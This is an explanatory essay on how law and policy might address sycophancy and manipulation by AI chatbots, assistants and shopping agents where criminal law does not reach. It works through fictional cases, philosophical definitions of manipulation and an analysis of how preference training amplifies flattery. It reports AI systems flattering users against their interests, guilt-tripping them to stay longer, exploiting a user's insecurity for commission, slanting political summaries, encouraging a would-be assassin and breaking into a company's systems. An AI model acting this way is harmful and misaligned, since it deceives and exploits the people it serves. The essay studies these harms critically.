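# Regulating manipulation and sycophancy by AI systems where no criminal law applies

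## Which harms the criminal law leaves out, and five example cases

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm their users through sycophancy and manipulation. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against their interests. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of engaging it. Both occur in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people now consult about money, health, family and politics.

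Much of the harm from manipulation and sycophancy by AI systems is lawful in the narrow sense that the conduct behind it is not a crime, although a civil or administrative rule may still forbid that conduct. If prosecutors have no role, someone still has to decide who should answer for the harm and under which rules. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in the US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, and list psychological harm as one of six kinds of harm that such bills might address.

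### Five cases

The following cases are fictional, and everyone in them is an adult.

*The business plan.* A woman asks a general-purpose assistant to review her plan for a bakery. The figures she pastes in show that the plan needs twice as many customers as the street is likely to supply. The assistant calls the plan bold and well thought out and tells her to trust herself. She spends her $60,000 savings on the lease and the ovens. The bakery closes within a year.

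*The goodbye.* A man talks most evenings to a companion chatbot, a program designed for an ongoing social or emotional relationship. Whenever he writes that he is going to bed, it replies that it will miss him and asks whether he is really leaving already. He feels guilty and stays, often for another hour. The app's company earns more the longer users stay.

*The quarrel.* A man has stopped speaking to his sister after an argument about who should look after their mother, but he is thinking of ringing her. He gives an assistant his side of the story. The assistant assures him that he was right to cut her off and owes her no explanation, and he doesn't ring her.

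*The shopping agent.* A woman tells her shopping agent, a program that finds and buys goods for her, that she hates how her skin looks in photographs. Months later, she asks it for soap. It recommends a $300 course of creams and mentions the photographs that will be taken at a wedding she is about to attend, and she buys the creams. The brand pays the agent's operator for every sale, but only the terms of service disclose this.

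*The voter.* A man who leans towards one of two candidates for governor asks a chatbot to explain their records. Everything it tells him is true, but it emphasizes his candidate's failures and the opponent's successes, and he changes his vote. He cannot know whether anyone at the company intended that slant or whether it was an unintended result of training.

### Why prosecutors have little to work with

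A crime normally has two parts, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) uses the legal scholar Hallevy's scheme, which sorts offences by the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. Some offences require knowledge, while others require only negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have known. Strict-liability offences, such as speeding, require no guilty mind. For offences that do require a guilty mind, the prosecutor has to identify someone who had it.

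*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that reviews the law there, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. An American federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took a similar view in August 2026. The company Perplexity offers an assistant that shops on Amazon's site for its users, and it kept the assistant running there after Amazon objected. Amazon invoked the federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Masnick, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction under one statute, and the digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, quotes the judges' own remark that there is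 "little to no existing caselaw" on who answers for such agents. The judges still needed a person behind the tool and decided it was the user, which does not help in the five example cases, where the user is the one harmed.

The company is a more promising defendant. Companies can commit crimes, but the Law Commission explains that a court will generally convict one only if it can attribute a human being's acts and state of mind to the company. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, after which prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the human safety driver.

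*AI and the Law* gives an example closer to persuasion. A company lets an AI system handle all its letters to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, so it makes them, and no employee reads the letters before they go out. English law makes it an offence to induce an investment agreement by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The company did not know of any particular false statement. It was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it, which may be hard to show if the behaviour was unforeseen or seemed very unlikely. Without proof of knowledge or recklessness, there is no criminal liability for the false statements.

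If that case would be difficult to prosecute, a prosecution over the business plan would fail. But recklessness may become easier to prove over time, because a company that has read several years of research on sycophancy will struggle to claim that it was unaware of the risk.

Fraud, in its ordinary form, also requires a knowing falsehood told for gain. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) points out that fraud statutes demand proof of intent to deceive, which an AI system lacks. Most of the harmful sentences in the five cases are also not false. "Bold and well thought out" is an opinion, and the voter heard only facts. The companion's claim that it will miss the user may well be untrue, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company knew it was untrue and meant to deceive the user.

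Whether a true but misleading statement can be a crime depends on the wording of the statute. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans from one bank, totalling $219,000. After the bank failed, he told the people collecting the debt for a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000, which was the size of the first loan. A jury convicted him of making a "false statement" to influence the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the offence does not cover statements that are misleading but true, and it sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were actually false. The government had accepted that a surgeon would be making a true but badly misleading statement if he told a patient he had done a hundred of these operations when 99 of the patients had died.

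*Thompson* interprets one false-statement law and does not affect the fraud statutes. The opinion also lists other criminal statutes that cover misleading statements, such as those on consumer product labels. Selective truth can therefore be prosecuted under some statutes, but not where the law prohibits only false statements or where no law applies. A chatbot summarising two candidates for governor is roughly in the latter position.

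It can also be a crime to encourage someone else's crime, and this is where flattery comes closest to being covered by the criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English law an accessory must encourage or assist the offender and must intend to do so. Very little encouragement is needed. On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a husband who says "oh goody" on hearing that someone intends to kill his wife has given enough encouragement to meet that requirement.

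Krook discusses this rule alongside the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. The chatbot said it was "impressed" and called the purpose "very wise". When he doubted that he could get into the palace, it told him he could. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did, but did not decide whether the AI was culpable and said little about Replika's liability. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

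None of the five cases involves an underlying offence. Opening a bakery, ignoring a sister and voting for a governor are all legal, so an AI system that encourages someone to do these things is not encouraging a crime.

Legislatures could write new offences. Krook wants strict-liability offences for AI developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, which would not require proof of a guilty mind. His main concern, however, is AI agents that hire people to carry out robberies and attacks. An offence of harmful flattery would have to distinguish the assistant that praised the bakery from a friend who did the same. The prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the praise caused the loss, whereas a private claimant typically has to show only that this is more likely than not.

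The Law Commission also cautions that people and companies already cause much harm for which nobody is liable, so a gap in liability is a reason for reform only if it defeats the purposes of imposing liability. For lawful flattery and selective truth, it seems more sensible to try the civil instruments before creating new crimes.

### Where crime begins

Some conduct close to the five cases is criminal. In some places it is an offence to encourage suicide, or to practise medicine or law without a licence. A chatbot's output is therefore close to criminal when it urges a despairing user towards suicide or gives diagnoses as a doctor would, though a prosecutor would still have to find a responsible person or company.

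Florida is testing how far criminal law can extend to AI companies. In April 2026 its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and the suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, the investigation focuses on the company. Florida law treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as a principal, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports that Uthmeier told reporters there is nothing new about holding corporations liable for crimes.

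Rinkerman (2026) reproduces the subpoena's demands in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. They include OpenAI's internal policies on users' threats of harm and organisation charts naming its executives on three separate dates. These records could help prosecutors identify an individual whose knowledge they can attribute to the firm. In late September 2026, Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* on a new filing in a separate civil suit that Uthmeier had brought in June. Rohrer still described criminal charges only as possible.

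Prosecutors do sometimes convict executives over dangerous products. Rinkerman cites the case of Gree, a manufacturer whose dehumidifiers caught fire. In 2025 a federal judge sentenced two executives who had sold the machines in the United States to 38 and 40 months in prison. The law required them to report the fires to the product-safety regulator, but they knew about the fires and kept selling for at least six months without doing so. The business plan and the quarrel involve no similar statutory duty to report, and no one who demonstrably knew of the danger.

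Authorities have also used civil law against conduct that would plainly be criminal if a human did it. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Masnick reports a general view that hacking charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in. The California Attorney General instead sued under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*.

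Civil lawsuits over the most serious harms also matter for lesser ones. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide, a federal judge let claims proceed in 2025 on the basis that a chatbot app can be a product and that its makers can owe a duty of care. The owner of the failed bakery would have to establish the same two points.

### Who could answer, and under what rules

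Three parties could be responsible for the harm. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it to the public in a product, and the user decides what to ask and whether to act on the answer. One firm may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission counts seven steps, from collecting the training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different firm may carry out each.

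Curl and Rozenshtein argue that an intervention works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. In the business plan and quarrel cases, that actor is probably the developer, who can train the model to flatter less. In the goodbye and shopping agent cases, it is more likely the deployer, who profits when users stay longer or buy more and can redesign the product. Responsibility in the voter's case is harder to assign without knowing where the slant came from. Users can protect themselves a little, such as by asking for criticism, but the man in the quarrel had no reason to ask, and his sister could not protect herself this way because she never used the assistant.

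Five instruments could bind developers and deployers. The quickest is company policy, meaning a firm's own rules for how its models should behave and what its customers may do with them, which the firm can rewrite whenever it likes. Consumer-protection law consists of general statutes against deceptive or unfair business practices, and public authorities do most of the enforcing. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report that a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on subjects including advertising, user retention and "model sycophancy".

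Civil liability is the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, and they enforce it by suing. A duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, would go further and require the provider to act in the user's interest and not exploit their trust. A legislature can also pass a statute against a particular technique, such as the companion's guilt-inducing farewell, or to regulate a particular kind of product.

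## What manipulation is, and how it differs from persuasion and deception

A statute or company rule against manipulation has to define the conduct it covers. Advertisers, doctors, friends and chatbots all try to change what people think and do, and most of that influence is harmless or welcome. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that separate manipulation from other kinds of influence. These definitions give the same answer for many everyday examples but differ on some of the five cases, mainly because they treat secrecy and intention differently.

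### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two ways to influence a decision, which are changing the options a person has and changing how the person understands them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer in summer, so late shifts bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she acts openly and her staff can still refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. Even then, the staff understand what is happening and why they comply, whereas manipulation interferes with that understanding.

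Deception means causing a false belief, and the standard definition requires that this be intentional. A true statement can deceive, like the surgeon's in *Thompson*. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, gives the example of an airline ticket advertised for "just $199" without its extra fees. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, because someone with false beliefs cannot properly judge their options. The dealership manager would deceive her staff if she threatened to sack them when she had no authority to do so.

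Manipulation is also possible without any false belief. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her, perhaps truthfully, that there may be lay-offs. He does this because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious, even though the lay-offs have nothing to do with the holidays.

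Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge changes how choices appear so that people predictably choose differently, without removing any option or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria may put the healthier food at eye level, or a surgeon may say that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. Nutrition labels are not hidden and exploit no such weakness. Susser and colleagues are less sure about a campaign in which the state of Minnesota told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but the purpose of publishing it may have been hidden.

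### Three definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the manipulator influences someone's decision without that person's awareness and intends the influence to stay hidden. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and tailoring the influence to the individual makes it more effective, but neither is necessary under this definition.

Susser and colleagues argue that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, and they defend this with two stories about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one, his friends parade martinis in front of him. He knows what they are doing, so if he gives in, the decision is still his. In the other, his friends secretly arrange for him to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues say only the second group manipulated him, although he did what he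 himself thought best.

An open guilt trip is the obvious counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018, revised 2026) points out that people ordinarily call guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging manipulative, even though the target can hardly miss them. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or gives in for a bad reason, in which case it is persuasion. This preserves the definition but puts many guilt trips in the same category as honest argument.

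Noggle's 1996 definition pictures a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's psychological levers, which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should follow the person's own view of what she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's levers away from the settings he considers ideal for her. The attempt doesn't have to be secret or successful.

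Because the standard is the influencer's own, sincere influencers do not count as manipulative. A critic asked Noggle about an advertiser who plays on people's emotions and honestly believes those emotions are appropriate. Noggle accepts that this advertiser is not acting manipulatively, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, but he adds that the advertiser may be doing wrong in some other way. This would be awkward for a regulator, since the firms that most believed in their products would be the hardest to regulate.

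Sunstein defines manipulation by how an influence treats a person's thinking. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he called an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he wrote that manipulation does not respect that capacity, and he accepted that no single definition covers every case. Neither version mentions intention, and Sunstein denies that manipulation must be hidden.

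This definition may cover too much. Dressing well for a job interview impresses people without giving them much reason to think better of the candidate, but few would call it manipulation. Barnhill (2016) objects that people properly make some responses without deliberating. If so, a lack of deliberation cannot distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. Susser and colleagues object instead that the word "sufficiently" hides a moral judgement. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper into releasing a hostage. If the trick was justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's judgement as much as it needed to, so it would not count as manipulation. It seems more natural to say that the police manipulated him and were right to do so.

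### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Noggle, like Susser and colleagues, holds that manipulation requires a manipulator who intends something. A chatbot may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, and its designers may not have foreseen what it would do. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of what social media algorithms do, because the standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that is often impossible to identify.

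The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones make people stay longer or buy more. Such an algorithm could end up using messages that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The companion's farewells in the goodbye case could have developed this way.

One response is to drop the requirement of intention, but the definition can then include influence that isn't manipulation. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of a man called Daniel, in whom someone unintentionally triggers a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but that person has not manipulated him. The article still favours a definition without intention, revised to cover algorithms but exclude Daniel's case.

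The companion may keep producing its farewells because they prolong conversations, whereas the influence on Daniel was not selected for its effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this kind of difference in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which discusses four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can map this incentive with a causal influence diagram, a chart that links the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the reward. The system has an incentive to change a fact if a path runs from its decisions, through that fact, to the reward. For the companion, the path could run from the farewell to the man's guilt, then to a longer conversation and a higher reward.

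A system with an incentive to manipulate users may not learn to do it, because training may be too short or the data too limited. The reward also doesn't explain everything a model does. A model can pick up guilt trips from novels in its training text even if nobody ever rewarded it for keeping users online.

Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent separately and define it by how a system functions, without assuming that it has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful message that a system tries once while exploring. Ashton, a co-author of the paper, had earlier set out four conditions for intending a result. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action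 will cause it, and benefit from it.

Researchers can also test whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose guilt-inducing farewells stop working on some users, and the companion switches to saying it has a secret to tell them, which keeps them online just as long. Carroll and colleagues would take this as a sign of planning, because the system changed its methods and kept its influence. If the companion had merely copied its farewells from fiction, it would probably keep using them.

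Engineers could use these tests to investigate intent, although it is still hard to establish. Applying Ashton's conditions requires knowing what the system predicts, and a language model's predictions about its users are not easy to read from its internal workings. Carroll and colleagues found no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should be enough. They also warn that leaving intent out would make a definition too broad.

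Covertness, the third feature, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, but they find it unclear whether being aware means knowing how the system makes decisions, how the company trained it, or simply that a system is involved. Asking users if they noticed anything doesn't show whether they were aware, since the question itself may prompt them to say they did.

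Judging harm requires comparing a person's situation with what it would have been without the influence. This is difficult for opinions, which change anyway, and people disagree politically about which changes are harmful. But if a definition of manipulation leaves out harm and counts all deliberate influence, it also covers a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the program is meant to change what pupils believe.

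### Could the intention be the company's?

A company's employees have intentions, even if its chatbot does not. In the goodbye case, they may have decided only to make conversations longer and released whichever version of the companion achieved that, without ever deciding to make anyone feel guilty.

Some philosophers think carelessness about how one influences people can be enough for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives the other person any reason to act. The encyclopedia suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing users in manipulative ways.

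This seems the most useful approach for regulation, because regulators don't have to decide whether machines have intentions. It also fits how firms develop products. A team that measures only how long conversations last, and never asks why users stay, meets Baron's description. If employees read transcripts in which users say they feel guilty about leaving, and keep the farewells anyway, their state of mind comes close to an ordinary intention to exploit guilt.

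Manipulation is easier to prove against a company than against a friend. Noggle doubted that blame and punishment suit manipulation, because one would have to know what the manipulator thought was true and appropriate. He suggested that this is partly why the law punishes forms of direct deception, such as fraud, but not other manipulation. His main examples are friends and partners, who keep no records of their reasons for behavior such as sulking. A software company usually has records of what it measured, which versions it compared and why it chose one.

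There is also precedent for defining manipulation without intention. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation (giving a false impression of supply and demand in a financial market) must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

### The definitions applied to three cases

*The goodbye.* The man can see that the farewells make him feel guilty, so for Susser and colleagues this looks like an open guilt trip, not manipulation. However, they also treat an influence as hidden if it defeats an assumption people normally rely on. In their example, the public discovers that frightening health warnings on cigarette packets exist only because the alcohol industry bribed officials, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. People would rightly feel manipulated, although the warnings would look the same. Similarly, the man may take the farewells as part of the companion's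 affectionate character, when the company keeps them because they increase its revenue. A newer definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) covers this situation directly, describing AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

For Noggle, it matters whether anyone at the company considered the guilt misplaced. Someone probably did, since few engineers would think that a user wrongs a chatbot by going to bed. Sunstein's definition applies most easily, because the farewells work through guilt and give the man little to deliberate about. They may also deceive him. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of companions that described themselves as "hurt by or fearful of" users abandoning them. A user who believes such a statement may hold a false belief, whatever the company intended.

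The shopping agent is close to the example that Susser and colleagues consider clearest. In 2017 a newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt insecure, which advertisers could use. Facebook called the report misleading. The shopping agent likewise uses a personal weakness at a chosen moment, and the woman doesn't know that the brand pays for the sale. Noggle would compare the agent's mention of the wedding with Jack's mention of the lay-offs, because her worry about photographs has little to do with buying soap. He would reach a different verdict if the operator sincerely believed she needed the creams.

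The definitions give different results if the agent announces its commission before recommending the creams. Much of the influence is then no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have less reason to call it manipulation. But the agent would still be using her insecurity to influence her, which is what matters for Noggle and probably for Sunstein. People who adopt Susser and colleagues' definition will tend to see disclosure as the remedy. Under the other two, a rule might have to stop the agent from using what she said about her skin.

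In the voter's case, Susser et al. and Noggle would both call the slant manipulation if someone at the company planned it, even though every statement was true. Noggle explicitly includes deliberately omitting relevant facts. If the slant was an accident of training, neither would call it manipulation, although the voter read the same words and changed his vote in the same way. Noggle's definition also wouldn't cover a company employee who sincerely thought these were the facts that mattered.

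Sunstein's definition gives no clear answer, because the voter did reflect on what he read, even though the selection was slanted. *Protecting Minds* (Douglas, 2026) defends a right against significant changes to our mental states through processes that are insensitive to reasons. The farewells seem to work through such a process, but this test gives no clear answer for the voter either, because he was responding to reasons, though a lopsided set of them. Under the functional approach, the answer depends on how the slant arose. A model that learned to please the people who rated its answers may have picked up their political leanings without any incentive to change votes.

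The company could argue that every summary leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. Passengers inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle him to push someone competing with him for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the need to leave things out doesn't excuse a deliberately slanted summary, though it does make an accidental slant harder to condemn.

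### What a legal definition would have to make observable

A court or regulator cannot see a hidden intention or a bypassed judgement, so a legal definition would have to rely on evidence of them. The most direct evidence of intention is what the company rewarded in training, what it measured in tests, and what its employees knew when they released the product. The chatbot's words alone are weak evidence, because the same farewell could come from engagement targets, commercial incentives or training data, all of which Knox and colleagues list among the possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions.

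*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends judging incentives, intent and covertness together when applying the European Union's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques. It warns that covertness is a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Covertness can at least be checked against what the user saw when deciding. In the shopping case, that means looking at the recommendation rather than the terms of service, which few customers read. The agent's logs would also show whether it retrieved the customer's remark about photographs before recommending the creams.

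Susser and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, influence is manipulation only if it succeeds, and it may be impossible to prove what changed one person's mind. They therefore prefer the term "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could act against such a practice without proving that it worked on a particular user. Experiments can help show what a reasonable person should expect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures how far people's beliefs shift during a conversation with a manipulative AI system. It builds on earlier work in which agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term shifts.

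A legislature could also avoid a general definition and list techniques, and Sunstein suggests starting with the most egregious practices. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025), in *DarkPatterns-LLM*, offer one such classification, with eight techniques:

- exploiting trust in authority
- emotional coercion
- pointing to what other people do
- suggesting that something is scarce
- anchoring, which means setting a reference point that skews later judgements
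- making the system seem human
- obscuring information
- exploitative personalisation

The goodbye involves emotional coercion and a system that seems human. The shopping agent is an example of exploitative personalisation. The voter's case fits none of the eight categories well, except perhaps obscuring information.

People don't always agree on how to apply such categories. Asif and colleagues had experts label examples of harmful answers, and agreement on a sample was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then asked six models, the newest from 2024, to identify the harms in 401 examples. On average, the models were right about physical harm 84% of the time, but only 71% of the time about harm to users' autonomy, the category that includes deception and coercive persuasion. The dataset is small and the models are old, so the percentages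 are weak evidence about current systems. But the gap suggests that manipulation is harder to recognise from text than dangerous instructions are.

In the voter's case, a single transcript would never be enough. An investigator would have to ask the chatbot the same question many times, swap the candidates' names and parties, and check whether the answers kept favouring one side. A consistent slant would rule out chance, and the company's records might then show whether anyone had wanted the slant, or had noticed it and left it in place.

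## What sycophancy is, how training produces it, and whether it deceives

The assistant may have praised the bakery plan without anyone at the company wanting it to. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. This kind of flattery is harder to address by law than a deliberate slant, because every step of the training that produces it can look reasonable.

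### Factual and social sycophancy

Factual sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false claim, or giving up a correct answer because the user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer in 2020. When the user doubts this without giving a reason, the assistant apologises and changes its answer to India.

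*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the positive self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. A model can protect it too much by affirming what the user did or by avoiding a challenge the user needs. In one example, a forum user who had found no bins in a park left bags of rubbish on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". A human on the forum replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

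The two kinds can conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. If the model replies that the user did what was right for them, it disagrees with the user's stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear. A test that counts only agreement would miss this sycophancy.

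Researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Most recognised open flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over softened feedback and a deferential tone. Of the 70 papers, 44 covered open agreement with checkable errors and only one covered quietly lowering standards for a user. Results also depend heavily on the test used. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark and the least on another. A company's claim to have reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless the company specifies which kind.

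### Agreement, error and warmth

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses users' claims, wishes or views of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or hold its ground. Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so the same praise would have been fine if the bakery's figures had been sound.

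A plain error also differs from sycophancy, because the model would have made it whatever the user thought. Researchers separate the two by first checking what a model answers when it doesn't know the user's view. Sharma and colleagues confirmed that assistants could say who wrote 15 famous poems, then had users credit the poems to the wrong poets. The assistants often went along with the mistake.

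Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, ran a similar test on everyday advice, where there is no correct answer. They asked a model each neutral question 30 times and kept the topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again, adding only that the user preferred the opposite. Across 17 models, between 5% and 56% of answers switched sides, depending on the model.

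Warmth and politeness are also compatible with candour. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy and warmth separately. In its example, a user believes the earth is flat, and his friends have just humiliated him for it. A good reply tells him that the earth is round and acknowledges that the humiliation hurt. Politeness becomes a problem only when it hides the conclusion, as when a reply opens with "the draft looks good" and mentions the fatal flaw among minor edits.

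Users may not clearly separate empathy from sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people, found that the qualities that make a chatbot seem empathetic overlap with those that make it seem sycophantic. It also found that people associate an excited tone with good qualities but dislike obsequiousness.

### What candour would look like

Pulipaka and colleagues' scoring rules roughly show what the assistants in the business plan and quarrel cases should have done. A model should weigh the evidence fairly, keep its praise and recommendations in proportion to it, and state its conclusion clearly. It should change its position when given new reasons, but not just because the user insists, and it should leave personal decisions to the user.

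A candid assistant would begin with the bakery plan's main problem, the shortage of customers. It could still say what is good about the plan. Because a lease is hard to undo, it might suggest testing demand with a market stall first. If the woman said she believed in the idea, the assistant would keep its assessment, but if she produced signed orders from local cafés, it would recalculate. She would still decide whether to go ahead.

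The quarrel is harder because the assistant has heard only the man's side. It could acknowledge that he is hurt, say that it can't tell from his account who was right, and ask how his sister would describe the argument. It wouldn't have to tell him to ring her. But his account alone can't justify a judgment as confident as "you owe her no explanation".

### How preference training works

Preference training starts with a model that can already answer questions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version.

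Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for it.) The standard model of pairwise choice, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

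Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the formula makes the flattering answer's reward higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

The last step has an exact solution if training works perfectly. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a candid one by e^(0.405/0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. If the original model gave both kinds of answer equally often, about 98% of the trained model's answers flatter. The share would be 60% with a weight of 1 and about 88% with a weight of 0.2. The raters' preference is mild in every case, and most of the flattery comes from how hard the developer optimises for that preference.

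This idealised example assumes that there are only two answers and that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the reward model has learned those choices perfectly from unlimited data, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real rewards reflect many qualities, including accuracy, which often favours the candid answer.

Even so, a reward that favours candour on average may not prevent flattery. Suppose there are ten equally common flattering answers. Raters choose nine of them over the candid answer 60% of the time, but choose the tenth only 1% of the time because it contains an absurd blunder. The average reward for flattery is then lower than for candour. Yet with a penalty weight of 0.1, about 98% of the trained model's answers would flatter, because training drops the blunder and keeps the other nine. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that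 the results of strong optimisation depend on the highest-scoring answers rather than the average ones.

### From human ratings to other causes

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, made an early case in 2023 that human ratings were partly responsible for sycophancy. They labeled 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset for 23 features and estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

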